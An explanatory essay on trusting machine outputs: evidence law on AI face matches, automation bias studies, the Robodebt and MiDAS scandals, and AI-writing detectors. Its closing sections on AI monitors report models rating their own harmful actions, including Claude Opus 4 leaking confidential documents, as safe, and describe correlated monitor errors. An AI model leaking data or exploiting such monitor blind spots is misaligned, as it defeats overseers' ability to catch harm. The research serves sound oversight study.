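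The best argument that the presumption covers AI is that the rule doesn't distinguish one kind of program from another. The Law Commission saw no reason to exclude computers from a presumption about mechanical instruments, and face-recognition software runs on a computer. The Ministry of Justice evidently thinks the presumption could apply to AI, since it included AI in its call for evidence on reform.

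However, the precedents concern speedometers, traffic lights and breath-testing machines, which measure or signal something in a known way. If *Cross on Evidence* was right to limit the presumption to instruments that people commonly know to work, the presumption would not cover a new AI system. A court might also follow *Dillon*, in which the Privy Council refused to presume a fact central to the offence. In a theft case that rests on a face match, the thief's identity is such a fact.

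The most defensible reading is that the presumption applies but proves very little. A court could presume that the software ran as its developers intended, but for the match to carry much weight, the prosecution would still have to prove how often the software picks the wrong person.

The nearest appellate guidance is *Bridges* (2020), a case about police powers rather than evidence, in which the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that this breached the force's equality duty, and that commercial confidentiality did not excuse the breach. The judgment doesn't bind a criminal court deciding whether to admit a match. But it would be odd to let a jury rely on software that nobody had investigated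 for bias when a police force must investigate the same software before using it in the street.

### Training data and prompts under section 129

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 could be a stronger safeguard because it makes a party prove the accuracy of information that people supplied to a machine. A defendant could argue that this includes training data, since the section applies to information supplied "directly or indirectly" and people labelled the photographs from which the software learned to compare faces. If many labels were wrong, the software's matches would be less accurate. On this reading, the prosecution would have to prove the accuracy of millions of labels that it has never seen, and few AI outputs would be admissible.

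The prosecution has a good answer, because Parliament was evidently thinking of information about the case, such as the prices that staff key into a till. The government's explanatory notes refer to information fed into the machine. Proving every label accurate would also be the wrong test, since a system can perform well even if some labels are wrong. The prosecution could add that training resembles calibration, and section 129(2) preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly calibrated. That argument is weaker, since calibration usually means checking a device against a known standard.

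The wording of section 129 also arguably excludes inferences. The Act defines a person's statement as a representation of "fact or opinion", but section 129 mentions only fact. On this reading, the section does not apply to a face match if the match is more like an opinion. Oddly, the prosecution would then have to prove that the inputs to a calculation were accurate, but not the inputs to an inference. A court could avoid this result by treating "this is the cashier's face" as a representation of fact, which is how the prosecution wants the jury to take it.

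Section 129 most naturally covers information that people supply for a search or a question. In the cashier's case, somebody attached her name to a custody photograph, and the prosecution would have to prove that the name was right. If an officer asks a language model to summarise the evidence and types "the cashier was alone with the till from 5pm", the summary may depend on that claim, so the prosecution must prove it. If he types "write up her admission", he has supplied an instruction and the loaded word "admission", but arguably no information that could be accurate or inaccurate. Section 129 may therefore not cover the prompts most likely to slant a report.

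### What the expert rules and the forensic code add

English criminal courts admit expert evidence only if it helps the court with something outside ordinary experience and has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission recommended putting a fuller reliability test into statute, but the government declined. Instead, the practice directions for criminal courts list matters for judges to consider, including the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods and whether the opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty.

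If an expert presents an AI system's result, these factors already call for much of what Rule 707 would require. A judge could ask for error rates on images like the one in the case. But the procedural rules define an expert as a person, so England has a similar gap when a detective reports a match without claiming any expertise. The defence can argue that he is in effect giving expert opinion, and the prosecution can reply that he is only reporting the software's output.

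The defence has some support from the Court of Appeal. In 2002 it listed ways in which a jury may identify a defendant from an image. The jurors can compare the image with him themselves, or hear from a witness who knows him, a witness who has studied the images at length, or an expert in comparing faces. The defence can question each of these witnesses. The court did not say that the list was complete, so the list does not rule out a software match. A judge also has discretion under section 78 of PACE to exclude prosecution evidence as unfair, but that section does not require the prosecution to prove anything.

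The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code is much more specific about testing. Made under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, it has applied in England and Wales since October 2023 to the forensic activities it lists. It requires laboratories and police units to validate their methods, including software, for their intended use before relying on them in casework. The regulator has also issued guidance on validating software that interprets DNA mixtures. A laboratory that had never tested such software on its own samples, like the police laboratory in the Hillary case, would struggle to show that it complied.

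Evidence produced in breach of the code is not automatically inadmissible. Practitioners must declare whether they have complied, and a court may take a failure into account, but a judge could still admit the result and leave the jury to decide its weight. The code also covers only the activities on its list, which would not ordinarily include a shop's use of theft-prediction software or an officer's use of a language model to draft a witness statement. English law therefore requires validation in forensic laboratories, where there is usually an expert to question anyway, but has no equivalent requirement for the shop or the officer.

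### Can judges apply these tests?

A common objection in both countries is that an admissibility test asks judges with no technical training to decide a technical question. Chief Justice Rehnquist raised it in 1993, when the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of scientific evidence. He doubted that they had the authority to become "amateur scientists". When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges some years later, only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. A judge without that understanding might accept a supplier's claim of 99% accuracy without asking about false matches.

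The usual reply is that jurors are no better placed. Capra made this point about deepfakes, adding that judges see many cases and can learn from experience. A judge can also ask who tested a system, on what material and with what result, without understanding how it works. In the Hillary case, Judge Catena excluded the DNA result because laboratory tests were missing, and did not have to decide which peaks to count. Judge McCullough likewise did not have to work out which pixels were wrong.

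However, both judges had help from the side opposing the evidence. Hillary's lawyers could draw on a rival company's criticisms, and the prosecution in *Puloka* had its own forensic analyst. If the cashier's solicitor cannot pay for an expert, the judge will hear expert evidence only from the side that wants the evidence admitted. Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 but rarely do. English criminal judges can direct the two sides' experts to meet and list their disagreements, but this does not help when only one side has an expert.

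An admissibility test would still help the cashier if nobody had tested the software, because the judge could see that there was no evidence of testing. It would help her much less if the supplier produced a long validation study that left out blurred images or people like her, because without technical advice the judge and her solicitor might not notice the omission.

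## Deference to machines where no law requires it

Admissibility tests protect the cashier only if somebody takes her to court. If the manager trusts the till's record and dismisses her, no judge will ask whether the till counts some sales twice. Automation bias is only one of several reasons he might trust the record.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it or heeding contrary evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes two kinds of error that result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. The manager would make a commission error if the till's list of sales in front of him showed the same £200 sale twice and he dismissed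 the cashier anyway.

Automation complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person stops monitoring the machine. A manager whose till has balanced for years, for example, may stop reading the list of sales. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, since someone who has stopped looking will make omission errors. But a person with automation bias may see the contrary evidence and still give it too little weight.

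Following a machine can also be sensible. Suppose a person gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a program gets 94% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions they will disagree about 236 times. The program will be right in 188 of those cases and the person in 48. Unless she has a particular reason to doubt the program, she should accept its answer whenever they disagree, though she will then be wrong 60 times in 1,000. Researchers cannot distinguish this reasonable reliance from bias if they only count how often people follow wrong advice.

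The shop may also have an incentive not to check the till. If it keeps what it deducts from wages, it profits from the till's errors, and it would have to pay an engineer to find them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term "automation bias" to organisations as well as individuals when they favour a system's output over contradictory information. That wording covers both an organisation that trusts its software too much and one that profits from not checking it, although only the first is mistaken about the software.

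### Experiments with wrong advice

Linda Skitka's first experiment could separate bias from reasonable reliance on a computer. She had 80 students fly simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick, watching a set of gauges and pressing a button at points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told those students that the aid sometimes erred but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a student who noticed a conflict had no good reason to follow the aid.

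The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study with pilots, in which automation bias was also a problem.

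More recent experiments have mostly tested medical staff. The largest effects come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how much harm a real product does.

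Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may only reflect that the second group got less help.

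A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, avoided this by recording each person's answer before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are far smaller than the mammogram figures suggest, perhaps because people are slower to abandon an answer they have already committed to.

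Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the same before-and-after design with 46 dermatology doctors and an AI system that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 answers. In 48 of these, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept the right answer 31 times. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The doctors were checking the citations, but the citations misled them. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

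Some reported rates of automation bias are very low, but they depend on how often the AI is wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of the observations, so they adopted about one in ten of its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

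### People who ignore good advice

The doctors in the citation study also often rejected correct advice. In 171 answers the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer in only 110 of them. By the published counts, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. The paper's title warns of false reliance, but the doctors in this experiment lost more right answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Accepting every answer would still be a poor rule for real patients, whose problems do not come as multiple-choice questions.

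*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews trials with a similar result. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. Specialists may be especially reluctant to defer. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this group with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who mostly kept to their own judgment.

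Judges also override machines often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges use risk scores and finds no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see them. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years. It is not clear that judges trust the tools too little, since one analysis found that the recommendations were wrong more often than the judges.

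Experience and access to information that the machine lacks seem to explain some of the difference between these groups. A judge has a defendant and a lawyer in the courtroom and may care about things the score does not measure, such as deterrence. A radiologist with a blurred image may have no other evidence. But people can defer to a machine even when checking it is easy. Skitka's students had only to glance at a gauge, but they were busy with the joystick, and accepting the aid's answer took no effort.

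An office that sends out thousands of demands for money is unlike any of these groups. Its staff may never look at a case in which the machine could be wrong, so they may make no individual judgment for the machine to bias.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their income each fortnight, and their payments depend on that income. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records and reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers examined the file, spoke to the person and could require employers to supply records.

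The scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt replaced this investigation with an average. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, sets out the steps:

1. The department took a person's income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
2. It compared the result with what the person had reported.
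3. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain.
4. If the person did not supply enough information, it decided that she owed a debt.
5. It recovered the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she would appear to owe A$3,250, even though the computer made no arithmetic error and nobody had overpaid her. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, had warned of the flaw in 2017 and told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

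The person could object by producing evidence of what she earned each fortnight. But the scheme covered benefits back to 2010–11, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and few people keep payslips from casual work for that long. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the department had the power to obtain these records itself. If the person did nothing, the department could add a 10% penalty, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia published.

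She could also appeal to a tribunal. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department applied each decision only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The government's own lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Ministers expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so they had a financial reason not to question the proposal.

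The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people still had a debt when officials recalculated it from real payslips. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, the month a class action began, and later admitted that those debts had no proper legal basis. It promised refunds and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. When it approved that settlement, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the two sides. A Royal Commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Justice Beach approved it in June 2026, and the last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

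### MiDAS

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to process unemployment benefits and detect fraud. The law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, later described how it decided cases. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports, in some cases by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did over a year. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud, and she had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

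MiDAS also had a fault that Robodebt lacked. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and reported by Government Technology point to a major problem importing data that often left the software without information it needed to determine whether there had been fraud.

By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Charette (2018) reports that a larger review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 34,000 wrongly accused people. Open Minds (2017) gives an error rate of 92% because fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. This is a weaker measure, since innocent people are more likely to appeal.

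Many accused people could not appeal in time. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice. The queue of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An advocate told FOX 17 (2016) that people took time off work to attend hearings and had their cases dismissed when they arrived.

The agency had less reason to correct the errors quickly because false findings of fraud brought in fines instead of showing up as losses in its accounts. Its fund, which came mostly from fines in fraud cases, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state's budget. This does not prove that anyone left the errors in place for the money.

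The agency said employees would check the findings starting in autumn 2015, and in 2017 the state agreed to wider reforms. Victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight, and the state has since chosen a contractor to replace it.

### How silence became proof

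Neither government needed a rule of evidence to presume that its computer was right, because each had built that presumption into its procedures. A mismatch in the data triggered a letter, and unless the person replied with good enough evidence, the mismatch became a debt or a finding of fraud. No official had to establish that the person had been overpaid.

This procedure treats silence as an admission, but silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who do not. Suppose an office writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and half of the debtors and half of the others never reply because their letters went to old addresses. The office will record debts for all 500 people who did not reply, though 400 of them owe nothing. That is 80%, the same share as among the original 1,000, so the office learned nothing from the silence about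 who owed money.

Replying was hard because claimants might not have the records they needed. An employer from six years ago might have closed, and the claimant might have thrown away her payslips. In Michigan, the agency held the file and often did not explain the accusation. The office could have looked for the evidence more easily than the claimant, but it had no need to, because a missing record counted against her, as it had against sub-postmasters.

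People who could not disprove a debt often paid it, which made the debt look correct. Automation bias may have made officials slower to doubt the debts, but the procedure would have produced false ones even if every official had privately distrusted the software.

### Would a human signature have prevented it?

A common response to both cases is that a person should have signed every decision. Michigan provides a rough test, because employees had some involvement in another 22,589 fraud findings from the same period. Charette reports that 44% of those were wrong, compared with 85% of the fully automated ones. At the 44% rate, the automated cases would have produced about 18,000 false findings instead of about 34,000. The cases that reached employees may have differed from the automated ones in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human involvement substantially reduced the error rate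 while leaving almost half of the findings wrong.

A signature would probably have done much less in the Robodebt case. According to BTW Media, staff handled the first phase manually in 2015, the online version began in 2016, and the department later involved more staff again. BTW Media also notes that averaging was older than the software. An officer who checked the woman's file would have found that her tax record, the division by 26 and the resulting debt were all correct under the department's policy. The error was in the policy, which people had signed. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, agreed to develop the scheme, although the document he signed reported advice that the law would have to change.

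Signing also does not make people check. In a second experiment, Skitka paired some students and added the word "Verify" to some of the aid's instructions. Neither measure reduced their errors. Officials with a quota of files to approve might do no better.

The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt debts also signed decisions, but they reached different results because they had to decide whether the evidence proved a debt and they did not work for the department. The officers who handled mismatches before 2015 did work for the department, but they had to find out what the person had earned. At their rate of 20,000 reviews a year, investigating 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years. A duty to investigate would therefore have prevented most of the false debts, partly by exposing errors and partly by limiting how many debts the department could raise.

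## AI systems that monitor people and other AI systems

An AI monitor is an AI system that judges the conduct of people or other AI systems, and flags or clears it. It works by inference, whereas MiDAS accused people of fraud by comparing figures under human-written rules. Banks use monitors to pick out suspicious payments, and universities use them to pick out essays that a chatbot may have written. AI companies use them to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

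Institutions may presume that a monitor's flag means wrongdoing and that the absence of a flag means all is well. The first presumption harms innocent people, who usually find out and have every reason to object. The second harms anyone who relied on the clearance. For example, a customer who loses her savings in a payment that the bank's monitor cleared may never learn that a monitor looked at it, and no one in particular is in a position to contest the clearance. An institution that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and may end up with a monitor that misses more wrongdoing because it flags less.

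### What a flag and a clearance are worth

In a hypothetical example, an AI company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The company's monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct. The monitor misses the other 10 harmful sessions.

As with disputed shortfalls, the result depends on how common the wrongdoing is, but it also depends on the monitor's threshold. The table changes one of these at a time.

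| | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Harmful sessions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 of 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Harm is ten times rarer | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 of 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Higher threshold: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 50 of 100 | 10 | 83% | 50 |

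If harm becomes rarer, perhaps because the agents have improved, a flagged session is less likely to be harmful. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches nine more harmful sessions but produces 9,000 more false alarms.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. If somebody reads each flagged session, the monitor is very useful, because it finds 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and people have to read only about 1,000 sessions instead of a million. If the company automatically closes the account behind each flagged session, it punishes 11 innocent customers for every guilty one.

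A session has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful before the monitor checks it. A flag raises that chance to about one in 12, and a clearance lowers it to about one in 100,000. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. A clearance multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.999, or about a tenth. Clearances are almost always correct, mainly because harmful sessions are rare.

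### AI-writing detectors

The calculation gives a very different result when the misconduct is common, as it seems to be in some universities. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector classified as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme forbade AI.

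Suppose half of 1,000 student essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 400 AI-written essays and five human ones, so 99% of its flags are right. But it misses 100 AI-written essays, which make up about one in six of the essays it clears. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 16 of them and about 10 human ones, so nearly four in ten of the students it flags are innocent.

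A false-alarm rate of 1% or less is plausible for the best detectors. Isley and colleagues studied applications going back to 2020, and GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence. This is a good test because hardly any of those essays could have been written with AI, but it only covers the detector's strictest setting. A university that also acts on low-confidence results, or on GPTZero's "mixed" category, in effect lowers the threshold. Honest students today may also write a little more like chatbots than applicants did in 2020.

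Some earlier detectors were far worse. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. *Who Wrote This?* warns that these figures may not apply to current detectors. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

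The 2023 test is still useful for judging how much weight to give agreement between detectors. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been at most three (91 × 0.613⁷). When a university runs a suspicious essay through several detectors and they agree, they may therefore just be making the same mistake.

Other research is hard to compare. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), vendors report high accuracy, while independent studies find substantial numbers of false positives and false negatives. This may be partly because they test different detectors on different texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises an important concern about who gets flagged, but it tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so it doesn't show how today's products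 treat autistic writers.

The meaning of a score is also unclear. *Who Wrote This?* describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes in an essay and gets the result "98% AI-generated". This could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and an AI system then rewrote. A student who wrote a full draft herself and asked a chatbot to polish the English could get the same label as one who typed in the essay question and copied the answer. Whether the first student broke the rules depends on what her university allows.

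### What universities accept as proof

In January 2026 a New York judge annulled a misconduct finding that began with an AI detector's score (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber 2026). Orion Newby, a first-year student, had handed in an essay after getting help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

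The university's academic integrity officer declared Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby's professor had expected the officer's team to examine the file and reach its own decision, but wrote to Newby that "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless he contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the person who made the decision is not meaningful. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice. The judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record, but did not decide whether he had used AI or how reliable Turnitin's detector is.

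At least one of the three detectors was badly wrong about Newby's essay. A score of 0% is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. Isley and colleagues explain that developers usually set detectors to avoid false alarms, which makes them miss more AI-written text. A guilty student could also try detectors until one gave the essay a low score. The officer should still have weighed the two results, since the evidence against Newby was also a detector score.

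Students have won cases inside universities too. A student in Houston successfully appealed an F given for alleged AI use (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). As with wrongful arrests, the known cases don't show how often the software is wrong.

Some universities now tell staff not to treat a detector's score as proof. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) described a score as a reason for further review and "not definitive proof of academic misconduct". The university told instructors to consider the student's previous work and the context of the assignment, and to talk to the student. It later dropped the detector because of a contract that would have let Turnitin train AI on student papers, not because of the detector's accuracy. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for responsible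 use over outright bans. It recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving the decision to each instructor, and that they design assessments that rely less on detectors.

An instructor's impression of an essay adds only limited evidence about whether AI wrote it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero had classified 68% as AI-written, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This comparison treats GPTZero as correct, so it slightly misstates the officers' accuracy if GPTZero made mistakes. An instructor who has already seen the detector's score may do worse because of automation bias. A student's earlier essays, or her answers to questions about her argument, are better evidence because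 they don't depend on whether the prose sounds like a chatbot's.

The Ministry of Justice's review of software evidence also covers plagiarism and fraud detectors, although university hearings are not criminal trials. A court that presumed such a detector was working properly would still not know whether 99% or 8% of its flags were correct.

### How one model judges another

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The monitoring model reviews the other agent's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. It then gives a verdict or a risk score, and a high enough score can block the action or send the case to a person.

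OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read signals inside a model as it runs, come first. A model then reviews the case, further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond. Screening with a simpler check first saves a great deal of work, but if a later layer receives only the cases an earlier one flagged, it cannot catch a harmful session that the earlier one cleared.

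Most research on the errors of such monitors comes from a related use, in which developers have one model, called a judge, grade another's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that judges produce false positives and false negatives, and that small changes in wording or in the order of the answers can change their verdicts. Most developers who use judges treat these verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections. The paper instead accounts for the judge's error rates in its estimates.

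A simple version of that correction shows how hard it is to count rare harms. If a monitor flags a share q of all sessions, catches a share s of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others (the false-alarm rate), the true share of harmful sessions is (q − f) / (s − f). In the example, q is 0.109%, f is 0.1% and s is 90%, which gives the correct answer of 100 in a million. But if f were 0.109%, the answer would be zero, and all 1,090 flags would be false alarms. Unless the company knows the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, it can't learn anything from the number of flags, and somebody has to read the flagged sessions.

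Models also judge their own work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions when a user presented them in a fresh conversation and when they appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that contained a security risk. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them.

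Models' leniency towards their own actions was strongest when they had just produced the action themselves, and much weaker or absent when a person or another model had. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere, so a monitor could do well in testing and then be lenient towards its own actions in use. The models in the experiment are no longer the newest, so the size of the bias may have changed. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that having the monitor judge each action in a fresh conversation is a simple precaution.

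### Why a second opinion can repeat the mistake

A fresh conversation does not help if the monitor and the agent share a misunderstanding. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy the accounts folder, and the agent deletes the old ledgers, interpreting "tidy" to include this. A monitor that interprets the word in the same way will judge that the agent followed its instructions. It may catch 90% of harmful sessions overall and still miss nearly all of those caused by this misunderstanding. Checking one Horizon terminal against another running the same software would have had the same weakness.

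*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice tests with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

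Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the rest. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it could not give credit for right answers that it would not have given itself. An AI company therefore has to choose between a monitor as capable as the agent, which may make the same mistakes, and an older, weaker one, which may share fewer of those mistakes but make more of its own.

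Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation, gives the same result (10 / 2.89). At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

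*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the other judges' votes diluted its answers without adding much information. Using a different type of system does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model designed for making judgments, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training. Some of the apparent errors may also be cases where the human raters disagreed.

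In the example with 100 harmful sessions, the first monitor misses 10. If a second monitor also misses 10% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will catch nine of those 10, leaving one. If instead it misses six of the 10, six sessions get past both monitors. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would report one missed session in 100 when the true figure was six.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, with independently established answers, to find mistakes that judges share. Comparing the judges only with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

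### What "the monitor found nothing" proves

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it used GPT-5.4, then its most capable model, to monitor its own coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, but none at the highest level of severity. How strongly this suggests that the agents did nothing seriously wrong depends on how often the monitor would have noticed if they had.

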